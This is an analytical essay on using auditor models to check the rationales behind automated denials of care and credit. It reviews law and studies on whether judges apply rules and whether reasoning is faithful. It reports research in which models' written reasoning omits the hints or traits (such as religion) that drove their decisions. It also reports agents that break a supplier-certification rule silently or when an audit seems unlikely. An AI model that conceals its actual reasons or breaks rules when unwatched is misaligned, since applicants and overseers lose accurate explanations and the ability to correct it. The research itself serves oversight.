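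Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to override the output and to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces. Article 86 gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The oversight duties do not apply yet, because amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

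The most detailed definition of human review is in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It covers automated systems that materially influence decisions in areas such as jobs, housing, credit and public benefits. A person who receives an adverse decision can ask for "meaningful human review". The reviewer must:

- have authority to approve, change or override the decision
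- consider the relevant primary evidence that is available
- have training for the task
- not default to the system's output
- have enough information to understand the system's purpose, limits, types of input and main factors

A reviewer who read only the rationale and the auditor's finding would not meet the requirement about primary evidence. The auditor model might itself fall under the law, which defines automated systems to include those whose classifications "guide, or assist" a decision about a person. An operator that kept a denial because the auditor had passed it would arguably be using the auditor this way.

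The Colorado right is weaker than the definition suggests. An organisation has to offer the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and only the state's attorney general can enforce the duty. The law exempts most decisions by health plans and other organisations subject to the federal health privacy law. It treats insurers subject to a separate Colorado law on algorithms as already compliant. It also excludes content moderation, so it would not cover the Reddit decisions that O'Herlihy and Català studied.

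These laws support the claim that people should have the final say in some decisions. None of them forbids a model from checking the reasons first, and Colorado's list of conditions would be unnecessary if having a human reviewer were enough to guarantee a proper review.

### Guidance for banks and accountants

On 17 April 2026, three US regulators replaced the long-standing official guidance on testing the statistical models banks use, such as those that score loan applicants. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, says the new guidance does not cover generative AI or agentic AI (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with some autonomy) because they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

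The guidance also excludes rule-based software that has no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. It therefore offers little help to a bank auditing its reasons for refusing credit, whether the bank uses a language model or a program of fixed checks. The guidance isn't enforceable, and the regulators expect it to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. They planned to ask for information on how banks use AI. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, an opinion article in American Banker, argues that the exclusion reflects the speed of change and doesn't mean that these tools need no governance. That seems right, since a lender's duty to give its actual reasons doesn't depend on which software it uses.

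The UK's Financial Reporting Council, which oversees the auditors of company accounts, published its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) three weeks earlier. The guidance concerns financial audits, but much of it applies to rationale audits too. It recommends having one language model review another's work where appropriate. It states that different models may catch each other's errors, and that even the same model can provide a meaningful review if the prompt gives it different priorities. The second claim needs testing before anyone relies on it, given the self-preference that Pombal and colleagues measured.

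The FRC also holds that the limitations of language models will always leave some risk of defective output, which human review can reduce. Reviewers need the competence to recognise a defect, and they may need to form their own view from the source material before comparing it with the output. In one of its invented examples, a model summarises the minutes of a company's board meetings, and the human auditor must still read the minutes. (The web version of the guidance opens with a warning that an AI tool converted it from a PDF and that nobody has verified the result.)

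### Screening every decision

One practical objection to relying on people is that independent human review reaches only some decisions. A Medicare Advantage plan must have a professional review every medical-necessity denial, but that person acts for the plan. Outside review starts only after a patient has appealed and lost, so patients who are too ill or discouraged to appeal never get it. Regulators' budgets also limit review. Colorado gave its law department $46,190 to implement the new act in its first year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time post.

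Human reviewers may also defer to the machine. A doctor facing a long queue of denials, each with a fluent rationale, can easily approve them without opening the files, and the approvals would still legally count as human review. People also make mistakes and disagree with one another even without a machine involved.

A model can instead read every decision and send the doubtful ones to people. Human auditors traditionally check a company's reported revenue by testing a sample of its contracts. In another example from the FRC, a language model reads all the contracts and extracts terms that might indicate a problem, such as refunds or contingent payments. It evaluates the less clear terms with separate prompts, and a program turns the results into a risk score. Human auditors then test the contracts that score above a threshold, but they don't check the classification of every remaining contract.

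The example depends on the purpose of a financial audit, which is to provide reasonable assurance that the accounts as a whole contain no material misstatement. A few missed contracts may not affect that assurance. But if a screening model misses an unsound denial of care, one patient bears the whole loss. The FRC itself notes that a procedure covering every item may give less conclusive evidence about each one than traditional testing.

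An illustration shows what an imperfect screen could achieve. Suppose that 800 of 10,000 denials have unsound rationales, and that the screen does as well as the model that Zhao, Xu and colleagues trained, catching 34 per cent of the unsound ones and wrongly flagging 16 per cent of the rest:

| | Unsound | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to a person | 272 | 1,472 | 1,744 |
| Not sent | 528 | 7,728 | 8,256 |

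Human reviewers who read 1,744 files chosen at random would find about 140 unsound rationales. With the screen, the same effort finds nearly twice as many. But the screen misses 528 unsound denials, which is too many to treat a pass as clearance. A legal audit could have quite different error rates, and the operator would have to measure them.

The operator should therefore also send human reviewers a random sample of the decisions that passed. In the illustration, 200 such files would contain about 13 unsound denials, enough to show that the screen was missing a substantial number. Without the sample, the operator would learn about the false alarms but not the misses. Mixing these files with the flagged ones, without labels, would also give reviewers less reason to assume that every file has a defect.

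How doubtful cases are identified also matters. In the FRC's contract example, the model refers a question to a human when its confidence is low. That is unlikely to be enough, because O'Herlihy and Català found that their auditor's ordinary confidence stayed high even when its classification reversed. More dependable triggers for human review would be a finding of "not supported" or "cannot be determined", different findings on repeated runs, and a decision that depends on an element requiring judgement, such as whether an aide could safely supervise the exercises.

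To limit deference, the reviewer should read the case file and record a provisional view before seeing the auditor's finding. This takes longer than confirming a result, so the operator must allow time for it. The operator can also occasionally include files with known defects to see whether reviewers still catch them.

A pass from the auditor should never prevent an appeal or make one harder. A patient who reads that a second AI system has confirmed the refusal may give up, although the auditor considered only the rationale and the file. The refusal letter should explain this limit or not mention the audit.

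### Who should be independent of whom

Using an auditor from a different model family helps to avoid shared errors, but it doesn't remove the operator's own interests. A health plan that runs its own audit chooses the prompt, the standard of review and the pass mark. If too many denials fail, it can change the wording until more of them pass. Diakopoulos writes that the value of an internal audit for accountability depends on the power and independence of the unit that carries it out. For a rationale audit, that suggests at least these separations:

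| Who or what | Should be independent of | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor model | The decision model's family | They may make the same mistakes |
| Team that sets the prompt and pass mark | Team responsible for the decision model's results | It could gain from a higher pass rate |
| Human reviewer | Anyone who made or approved the decision | People tend to defend their own decisions |
| Body that hears appeals | The organisation that made the decision | It must be free to rule against that organisation |

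A human reviewer is not automatically independent. Under the Colorado law, the organisation that uses the automated system picks the reviewer, who may be its own employee. The Medicare review entity is better placed to be independent because CMS hires it. Diakopoulos also points out that an audit does not guarantee accountability, since someone still has to understand the findings and act on them. An internal team that finds a faulty denial can therefore help the patient only if it has the authority to have the case reopened.

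The case file is the hardest part to make independent. Even an outside auditor with its own model and prompt would normally work from documents the plan had selected. A regulator could test that selection by getting a random sample of patient records directly from nursing facilities and comparing them with the files the plan supplied. It could then run the auditor on both versions and see how often the missing documents changed the finding.

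## Does the auditor's verdict depend on the rule it is given?

A complete case file and an independent operator are of limited use if the auditor model doesn't apply the rule in its prompt. The original denial for the man with Parkinson's disease relied on the claim that he would not improve. An auditor would correctly reject that denial whether it applied section 409.32(c) from the prompt, relied on what it learned about that section in training, or simply treated ending a sick man's therapy as wrong.

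If Medicare made improvement a condition of coverage, only an auditor that read the new text would change its finding. An auditor that doesn't read the rule has the same problem whenever an exception applies or the facts suggest the wrong verdict, and audits are most useful in those cases.

### Deleting, swapping and negating the rule

Sadhu and colleagues measured how far verdicts depend on the rule, using five models and 20 domains that ranged from EU data protection law to Reddit's content policy. They took 200 cases from each domain, except for one that had only 146. Each prompt contained a rule, the facts of a case and a request for a one-word answer, "Compliant" or "Non-compliant". They then repeated the question with the same facts and one of three changes:

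- deletion, which left the rule blank
- a swap, which substituted a common rule from another domain
- negation, which turned "must" and "shall" into "must not" and "shall not", where the rule contained those words

For each change, they recorded whether the verdict changed:

$$c = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } V(d, R) \neq V(d, R') \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here *V* is the verdict, *d* the facts, *R* the original rule and *R′* the changed one. Rule sensitivity is the average of *c* over all tests, so a model whose verdict changed in 8 of 100 tests would score 8 per cent.

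| Model | Deleted | Swapped | Negated | All changes | Accuracy with rule | Accuracy without rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.2% | 11.8% | 13.5% | 9.4% | 90.3% | 90.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 7.6% | 10.3% | 6.5% | 8.9% | 90.3% | 91.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.1% | 9.5% | 8.4% | 8.1% | 90.9% | 87.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 7.9% | 6.0% | 7.0% | 91.9% | 91.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 1.4% | 1.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% | 51.1% | 50.0% |

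The four general-purpose models were correct in about nine out of ten cases when given the rule, and almost as often without it. Two of them did slightly better without it. A high accuracy score on these cases therefore doesn't show that a model applied the rule.

Llama Guard 3 was trained to sort content into 14 fixed safety categories. Sadhu and colleagues put the regulation where those categories normally go, and the model answered "compliant" almost every time. This is a good reason not to repurpose a safety filter as an auditor, but it is weak evidence about how other models treat rules.

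Sadhu and colleagues also compared the general-purpose models with a benchmark of about 50 per cent, the rate at which verdicts would change if the answers before and after were unrelated. All four changed their verdicts far less often. The comparison is not very informative, since any model that reads the facts will tend to give the same answer twice about the same case.

### Whether the cases were too easy

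Low sensitivity may only mean that the facts gave the answer away, as they would for a company that sold its customers' medical records.

To test this, Sadhu and colleagues picked out the cases that each model got right with the rule and wrong without it. Each general-purpose model had 94 to 187 such cases, and Llama Guard 3 had 49. Swapping the rule changed the verdict in 73 to 100 per cent of these cases, compared with 8 to 12 per cent of all cases for the general-purpose models. Models therefore seem much more sensitive to the rule when a correct verdict depends on it, and the low overall figures may mostly reflect easy cases.

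The control is weaker than those percentages suggest, because it includes only cases where the model's verdict with the original rule differed from its verdict with no rule. A swapped rule is about as useless as no rule, so a model given one will often return to its no-rule verdict, which counts as a change. Each model's verdicts in these cases leaned one way with the original rule and the other way with the swapped rule, so pairing the two sets at random would have produced changes 67 to 100 per cent of the time. Only Llama-3.1-8B was clearly above its own random rate, at 78 per cent against 67.

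Some of the selected cases may also be so borderline that any change to the prompt could flip the verdict. If so, deleting the rule should correct about as many verdicts as it spoils. That is roughly what happened with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and with Mistral-7B deletion corrected about 180 verdicts and spoiled 120. With Llama-3.3-70B, the largest model, deletion spoiled 187 verdicts and corrected only about 50, so its verdicts appear to have depended on the rule.

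Negating the rule is a harder test because the prompt still contains a relevant rule, but with its obligation reversed. Negation changed only 17 to 52 per cent of verdicts in the same groups of cases. Each group had only 23 to 53 cases, and reversing an obligation doesn't always reverse the right answer.

The dataset itself provides better evidence for the easy-case explanation. An earlier study, *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026), removed the stated outcomes from the same cases and tried to separate violations from compliant conduct using crude methods. A program that only counted words, without seeing the rule, reached an AUROC of 93 per cent. A measure of positive and negative sentiment learned from film reviews reached 91 per cent. Evidently, the violations are described negatively enough to be identified by their wording.

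Rule sensitivity was also higher on other material. Llama-3.3-70B had a rule sensitivity of 32 per cent and an accuracy of 79 per cent on ContractNLI, where the model decides whether a contract excerpt supports a statement. Its rule sensitivity was 26 per cent on a set of legal questions from LegalBench, but its accuracy was no better than chance, so some of the changes in its answers may have been guesses. A designer should therefore measure rule sensitivity on cases like the ones the auditor will receive.

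The study's prompt also cut each rule off after 300 characters, or roughly fifty words. The Medicare text from section 409.30 to section 409.35 would have ended long before the provision on restoration potential, so no model could have used that provision. The cutoff may also explain why rules with more exceptions did not produce higher sensitivity, since exceptions often come late in the text. All five models were open ones that Sadhu and colleagues could run themselves, and none was nearly as capable as the best models of 2026.

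### What changes inside the model

Changing the rule might affect the model's internal processing without changing its verdict. Sadhu and colleagues looked for such effects in the activations, the numbers a model computes as it reads a prompt. For each domain, they averaged the activations separately for compliant and non-compliant cases, and used the difference between the two averages as a direction that separates the groups. They then measured how far each change to the rule moved a case's activations along that direction.

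On average, the score moved by 13 to 23 per cent of its original size. Sadhu and colleagues take this as a sign that the rule has limited influence on the part of the model that predicts compliance, but they acknowledge that the model may represent the rule elsewhere.

Small shifts in activation are hard to interpret. In one of the researchers' examples, swapping or negating the rule reversed the model's verdict but moved the activation by less than 8 per cent, so a shift of 13 per cent could matter a great deal for a case near the boundary. Verdicts also didn't reliably change most in the domains with the largest internal shifts. When the researchers pushed the activations of two models along this direction, accuracy didn't significantly improve.

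The probe is more useful for research than for designing an audit. It requires access to the model's internals, which commercial providers rarely give, and the behavioural test is a more direct way to check whether the verdict depends on the rule.

### Whether quoting the clause first helps

Many audit designs, including the one O'Herlihy and Català used for Reddit, ask the model to cite a rule before it gives a verdict, in the hope that this will make the verdict depend on the rule. Sadhu and colleagues tried a simple version by telling each model to copy out the most relevant clause and then answer.

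They compared accuracy under the two prompts on cases where Llama-3.3-70B's verdict had never changed, and separately on cases where at least two of the three changes had altered it. Across five models, none of the ten comparisons showed a significant improvement. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell significantly, by 2.8 percentage points, on the cases where Llama's verdict had never changed.

This is a reason not to assume that citation fixes the problem, but it doesn't show that citing first is useless. The quoting prompt also restored the full text of the rule, so two things changed at once. The two Llama models were already about 92 per cent accurate on the never-changed cases, which left little room for improvement. More importantly, the comparison measured accuracy rather than rule sensitivity. A model that stopped guessing from the facts and started applying the clause could have given the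 same right answers as before.

A correct citation is poor evidence that the model applied the rule. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) trained a small model to name the violated clause whenever it judges something unsafe. In their detector study, Sadhu and colleagues found that this model named the right clause 91 to 95 per cent of the time. But when they replaced that clause with one that permitted the same conduct, the verdict changed in only 7.1 per cent of cases. The model had learned to identify the relevant clause but made little use of what it required.

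That model gives its verdict before the clause number and doesn't write out its reasoning, so the result may not extend to an auditor that works through the elements first. There is some reason to expect such an auditor to do better.

### Cases that require the rule

In the detector study, Sadhu and colleagues built 200 sets of cases that a model cannot solve from the facts alone. In one set, a bank may use simplified checks on dormant accounts below a certain balance, and the account holds $2,500.

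| Limits in the rule | Retail account | Institutional account |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 for retail, $5,000 for institutional | Violation | Compliant |
| $5,000 for retail, $1,000 for institutional | Compliant | Violation |

Both versions of the rule contain the same words and numbers. A model cannot determine the outcome from the rule alone or from the account alone. It must identify the type of account, find the limit for that type and compare it with the balance. A model solves the set only if it gets all four answers right, which would happen about 6 per cent of the time by random guessing.

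Llama-3.1-8B solved none of the sets when it had to answer immediately, which is no better than giving the same answer every time. When Sadhu and colleagues let it reason step by step, it solved about 74 per cent of the sets in a sample of 40 (95 per cent confidence interval 59 to 85 per cent). They caution that the longer answers also used more computation, so the comparison doesn't prove that the reasoning itself caused the improvement.

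Even so, this is the most encouraging result for rationale audits. The same model changed its verdict in only 7 per cent of tests in *Verdict Without the Rule*, where it had to answer in one word and could usually reach a verdict without the rule. An auditor that fills in an element table before giving its finding is much closer to the step-by-step condition than to the one-word condition.

Li and colleagues found a similar benefit. They took content that broke one rule in a list and deleted that rule, so the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B changed its verdict in 64 per cent of cases, and in 82 per cent when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, which its developers had trained specifically to apply custom policies, changed its verdict in only 36 per cent, so specialised training evidently does not guarantee that a model will apply the policy it is given.

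Stronger models also change their verdicts when the policy changes. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) asked five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, to judge whether AI agents had behaved safely, first under a strict policy and then under a lenient one covering the same risks. GPT-5.6 Sol changed 118 of 200 verdicts (59 per cent), all from unsafe to safe. The other four models changed between 32 and 71 per cent of theirs. Of the 516 changes across all five models, only one was from safe to unsafe.

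Weng and colleagues deliberately included many ambiguous cases, so these rates are not directly comparable with those of Sadhu and colleagues. Human labels under strict and lenient standards differed for half of the 300 cases in their pool. If the 200 test cases had a similar mix, the model that changed 71 per cent of its verdicts probably changed some that should have stayed the same.

Weng and colleagues also checked whether verdicts changed when they shouldn't. Two runs of an identical prompt disagreed in 0.7 to 6.8 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Moving exceptions to the front of the policy, without changing its meaning, altered up to 9.1 per cent of verdicts beyond that background rate. With GPT-5.6 Sol, harmless rewrites changed no more verdicts than rerunning the prompt. The researchers conclude that judges react about as strongly to cosmetic changes as to real ones. That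 seems too strong, because the real changes had several times the effect.

Other evidence is mixed. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) found that models that screen images often keep their decision when the policy changes. Larger models do better but still make this mistake. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) reversed the criterion that a small model used to grade health advice. The model reversed its verdict in only 17 per cent of cases for one set of answers and 32 per cent for another. However, another small model wrote the reversed criteria and may have made mistakes.

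By contrast, *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found that exam scores rose and graders agreed less with each other when they worked without their marking scheme. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), the content of the criteria affected a judge's strictness more than the choice of model did. These findings are compatible with the others because written criteria can make a model stricter on average while it still misses what one clause requires in a particular case.

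### Testing an auditor with an amended rule

None of these experiments asked a model to check another model's rationale, so an audit designer needs to run a separate test that changes only the rule text and keeps the file, the decision and the rationale fixed. Ordinary cases cannot replace this test because section 409.32 has stayed the same for decades, and an auditor that relied entirely on its memory of that section could reach the correct verdict in every real case about restoration potential.

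For the man with Parkinson's disease, an obvious change to the rule is to remove section 409.32(c). The denial remains unsound after this change because it still needs the premise that a patient who will not improve does not need skilled services. Section 409.32(c) contradicts that premise, but removing the section does not add the premise to the rule. The auditor should therefore change its explanation but keep its finding. To reverse the finding, the designer has to add the premise.

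| Rule text in the prompt | Right finding | Right explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Current text | Not supported | Section 409.32(c) contradicts the missing premise |
| Section 409.32(c) removed | Not supported | Nothing in the text supplies the premise |
| Section 409.32(c) removed, and 409.31 amended to exclude patients who will not improve | Supported | Section 409.31 now contains the premise |
| Whole text swapped for the Korean article on outsourcing | Not supported | The text does not contain the cited section |

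The second row can reveal when the auditor relies on memory. If the auditor still cites section 409.32(c) as forbidding the denial, it is using a provision that is not in its prompt. A designer who recorded only the finding would miss this.

In the amended version, the new sentence belongs in section 409.31 because the rationale cites that section. It should explicitly override the other sections, which may assume the opposite. The amended version must also omit any other passage that repeats the point about restoration potential. In the note, the therapist predicts no further gains in walking. For this test, the therapist should predict no further gains of any kind in every version, because otherwise an auditor could reject the denial for a factual reason unrelated to the amendment.

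An auditor might pass this test by noticing that the new text sounds harsher. The design of the bank example can be reused here to prevent that. Suppose a second patient with an otherwise similar file is recovering from a broken hip, and her coverage ends for the same stated reason, that she will not improve. One invented version of the rule makes improvement decisive only for patients with fractures, and the other only for patients with progressive diseases.

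| Improvement is decisive for | Man with Parkinson's disease | Woman with a broken hip |
|---|---|---|
| Fractures only | Not supported | Supported |
| Progressive diseases only | Supported | Not supported |

Each patient and each version of the rule now has one supported and one unsupported denial. The auditor passes only if all four findings are right.

The test also needs controls. Running each prompt several times shows how often the finding changes by chance, and rewording section 409.32(c) without altering its meaning shows whether the auditor reacts to style. The prompt should contain the whole rule text that the auditor will use in practice, because an auditor that applies one amended sentence correctly might overlook it among six sections. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026), verdicts on 65 to 79 per cent of rules shifted significantly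 when the judge saw the rule within its full set instead of alone, and nearly all the shifts were towards leniency.

The score should count findings that are correct under the amended rule, not just findings that changed. *TenetBench* (2026), which tests models against professional codes of ethics, makes the same distinction for its own judge, whose verdicts can depend on the norm it is given without applying that norm correctly. A handful of amended rules can reveal a serious failure but cannot rule one out.

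A strong model may recognise that an amended regulation is not the real one. The specimen prompt tells it to use the attached version and no other law, so a finding based on the real law is an error. If the auditor applies the attached text but notes that it differs from the published version, the designer should count the finding as correct and keep the note, because in a real audit such a note could reveal that someone had loaded the wrong text.

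## Are the stated reasons the ones that produced the decision?

An auditor could pass the amended-rule test and still approve a rationale that had nothing to do with the decision. A rationale is unfaithful if it includes reasons that played no part in the decision or leaves out reasons that did. Hase and Potts warn models against both in one of the prompts in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026).

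An auditor model cannot tell from reading a rationale whether the stated reason produced the decision. Suppose two lenders' models each refuse the same applicant and write that her debts are too high. The first would have approved her if she had owed less, but the second would have refused her anyway because of how she wrote her covering letter. The rule, the file and the rationale are identical in both cases, so an auditor that reads only those cannot tell the two refusals apart.

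Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) use "faithful" in another sense in *Verify Before You Commit*. They call a reasoning step unfaithful if the available evidence does not support it. An auditor can check for that support by reading, but well-supported steps may still have had no influence on the decision.

### What experiments have found

Researchers test faithfulness by changing the prompt or the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues biased prompts, for example by suggesting a wrong answer or reordering the options in a multiple-choice question. The models' answers shifted, but their written reasoning did not mention why. In the same year, Lanham and colleagues altered the reasoning. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes several of their tests, such as asking for an answer without reasoning or replacing the reasoning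 with filler. If the answer stayed the same, the model probably did not need the reasoning. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) adds a test that inserts an error into the reasoning and checks whether the error carries through to what the model writes next.

Newer models write long reasoning before they answer, but that reasoning can still omit what influenced the answer. In a 2025 experiment, Chen and colleagues planted hints in multiple-choice questions. When a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. The unfaithful reasoning was longer than the faithful reasoning, so the detail in a rationale does not show that it is faithful.

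*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the design with 12 open-weight models, 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The rate at which models acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. The average rate was 53.9 per cent for hints that appealed to the model's tendency to agree with the user. In a benefits file, the closest equivalent to such a hint would be a supervisor's note recommending refusal.

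These percentages depend heavily on how researchers decide what counts as an acknowledgement. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so small differences between studies mean little.

Young also used a keyword search and found acknowledgements in about 87.5 per cent of the preliminary reasoning but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgement. A simpler explanation is that final answers are usually shorter and leave more out. Either way, the rationale an affected person receives is more like a final answer, so an operator should keep the preliminary reasoning, where the provider supplies it, and give it to the auditor.

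Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, studied decisions closer to those a rationale audit would cover than exam questions with planted hints. They had seven models decide on loans, job interviews and university admissions, and changed one feature of each application at a time. In one loan case, adding a sentence about the applicant's religion reversed Claude Sonnet 4's decision. Neither response cited religion, and the model treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in one and as a weakness outweighed by creditworthiness in the other.

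Across 2,500 loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Its reasoning mentioned religion in only 12.4 per cent of the responses where the decision flipped. The applications were synthetic and the models date from 2025, so the figures may not hold for current systems. But for every model tested, at least one factor like this influenced decisions and was mostly missing from the reasoning.

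Written reasoning can also be worse than the process behind it. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) describes "silent error corrections", in which a model makes a mistake in its written reasoning and corrects it internally but leaves the text unchanged. An auditor would rightly reject such a rationale, even though the decision might be correct.

### What US credit law requires

For US lenders, an unfaithful rationale can break the law. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses credit to give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", so a lender may not cite a factor it didn't use. The lender must also disclose the principal reasons, and if it used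 a credit scoring system, it may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason.

The required reasons can be brief. A lender may write "length of residence" without explaining why it counted against the applicant, and according to the commentary, more than four reasons are unlikely to help. But the lender must disclose a factor such as the age of the applicant's car even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear. According to a copy of the Federal Reserve's version of the regulation posted on CustomsMobile, ticking a box on the sample form does not satisfy the duty if the listed reasons are not the factors the lender actually used.

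The commentary discusses scoring systems and "judgmental" systems, and for judgmental systems it refers to what "the person making the decision" actually reviewed. A language model does not fit either description well, but the general accuracy requirement is not limited to one method.

Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes the 1976 legislative history on the purpose of these notices. Applicants should learn, for example, that they were refused because they had recently changed jobs or already had too much debt. An applicant who receives a false reason may spend a year paying off debts and then be refused again.

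### A notice that passes the audit

Consider an invented lender that may refuse applicants whose monthly debt payments exceed 40 per cent of their income, unless other strengths outweigh the debt. An applicant has a ratio of 43 per cent and modest savings. She attaches a letter in informal English with a few mistakes. The decision model refuses her and writes:

> Your monthly debt payments are 43 per cent of your income, which is above our limit of 40 per cent. Your savings are not large enough to offset this.

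The auditor model confirms that the policy contains this limit, that both figures match the file, and that a reasonable reviewer could find the savings too small. It returns "supported". The lender then runs the decision model 30 times on each of four versions of the application:

| Version | Refusals in 30 runs |
|---|---|
| Original | 24 |
| Letter reworded but still informal | 23 |
| Letter rewritten in formal English | 9 |
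| Original letter, debt ratio lowered to 35 per cent | 2 |

The debt ratio clearly mattered, so the notice is accurate, but it is incomplete because the style of the letter mattered too. The reworded version shows that the model was not simply reacting to any change in the text. Refusals fell from 24 to 9, so the lender would struggle to argue that style was not a principal reason.

Adding "style of letter" to the notice would make it more accurate, but style is a poor reason to refuse a loan, and using it may put some immigrants at a disadvantage. The better remedy is to remove the letter from the decision model's input and decide the application again.

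Arcuschin and colleagues found a similar but much smaller effect in two of Google's Gemma 3 models, which approved formally written applications 3.3 and 4.4 points more often. Averages like these can include large effects on borderline applicants, because a different writing style is unlikely to change the outcome for someone with no debts or no income.

### Whether an explanation composed afterwards is enough

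Nguyen and colleagues hold that accountability has always relied on the explanation an actor offers, so they would treat a rationale as testimony even if the model wrote it after reaching its decision. An affected person could use a rationale to contest a decision, and a developer could use many rationales to notice that training had changed a model's behaviour.

Their experiment supports the developer's use. They trained three models on rules of thumb that favoured self-interest over honesty, then gave them dilemmas such as whether to reveal that executives had interfered in an investigation. About 85 per cent of one model's rationales became self-interested, citing, for example, the need to protect a reputation. The rationales therefore gave evidence about the training, although nobody had shown that any one of them caused the choice it accompanied. The researchers acknowledge that they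 cannot fully separate the effect of the rules from that of the writing style in the training data.

In the same experiment, the models trained to break norms stated their positions most explicitly and consistently, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that such accounts are harder to contest. This is a particular problem for a text audit because it rewards explicit and consistent reasoning.

How far the argument works depends on the legal question:

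| Question | Is a sound explanation enough, whatever caused the decision? |
|---|---|
| Does the rule allow this outcome? | Yes. The answer depends on the rule and the facts |
| Do the stated grounds justify the decision, as under *Chenery*? | Largely. The reviewer tests the grounds the decision-maker gave |
| Has a US lender disclosed its actual reasons? | No. A valid reason that the lender did not use is a false disclosure |
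| Did a forbidden trait affect the decision? | No. The rationale may cite a lawful reason and leave out the trait |

Medicare coverage for the man with Parkinson's disease depends on whether he meets the criteria, and an appeal can settle that without knowing what happened inside the decision model. The credit applicant has a separate right to learn why the lender refused her, which a good argument that the lender could have refused her does not satisfy.

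### Breaches that a reader might not notice

A rationale can also leave out the rule that the decision breaks. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models act as a company's purchasing assistant. The prompt included a regulation on environmental certification for suppliers. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, and the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800.

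A language model classified the stated reasoning in 6,743 cases where the agent recommended an uncertified supplier. In 96.0 per cent, the agent mentioned the regulation. Often it openly overrode the rule, but sometimes it named the rule and then recommended the supplier anyway without addressing the conflict. In the other 4.0 per cent, classed as "silent", the agent gave only other reasons, such as price and delivery time.

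The average is low partly because of the mix of cases. When nobody pressed the agent to break the rule, 7 to 27 per cent of non-compliant answers were silent, depending on the model. When an employee pressed the agent and it had no extra instruction to obey the law, the share was at most 5 per cent, perhaps because some employees' messages mentioned the regulation. Not every case was a breach in the ordinary sense, because one version of the prompt told the agent that the rule was not mandatory.

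A high compliance rank did not guarantee a low rate of silent cases. Mistral Small ranked second for compliance but had the highest overall rate, at 7.4 per cent. Llama 4 Maverick ranked third and had the lowest, at 1.6 per cent.

Okamoto and colleagues describe silent violations as violations that an audit of the reasoning cannot catch, which is true if the reviewer sees only the reasoning. An auditor model that also has the regulation and the list of suppliers can check whether the recommended supplier has a certificate. It would miss the breach only if the file did not show who was certified.

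An agent can also mention the rule without explaining why it broke it. Gemini 3 Flash always complied when the prompt stated the rule as a command, but complied only 34 per cent of the time when the prompt added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400. The classification records whether the agent mentioned the regulation, not whether it admitted that the weak penalty had changed its recommendation. The researchers could identify that influence because they ran the same request with and without the penalty.

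### False facts and patterns across cases

A faithful rationale can still rest on a false fact. Suppose the applicant's true debt ratio is 31 per cent, but her credit report includes someone else's loan, which raises the reported ratio to 43 per cent. If the decision model refuses her solely because of that ratio and says so, it has given its actual reason and applied the policy correctly to the file, so an auditor with the same file will agree with it.

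The applicant is often the best check on the stated reasons, if the notice is specific. According to the CFPB's commentary, a separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires lenders to disclose when they relied on outside information, but disclosing that the lender used a credit report is not enough under Regulation B. If the lender refused the applicant because of overdue debts in that report, the notice must cite those debts, and she can then object if they are not hers.

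A false reason can be harder to detect when a document really is missing. A lender may decide an incomplete application if it contains enough information, but may not then give "incomplete application" as the reason. An auditor that finds a document missing from the file would probably accept that reason. It would need the processing records to discover that the decision model had assessed the application and refused it because of the applicant's income.

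Unequal treatment may not show in any individual file. If a lender's approval rate is 3.7 percentage points higher for one group than for another, the lender can still cite a real debt and a real limit in each refusal. An auditor could read all the refusals, correctly find each one supported, and miss the difference.

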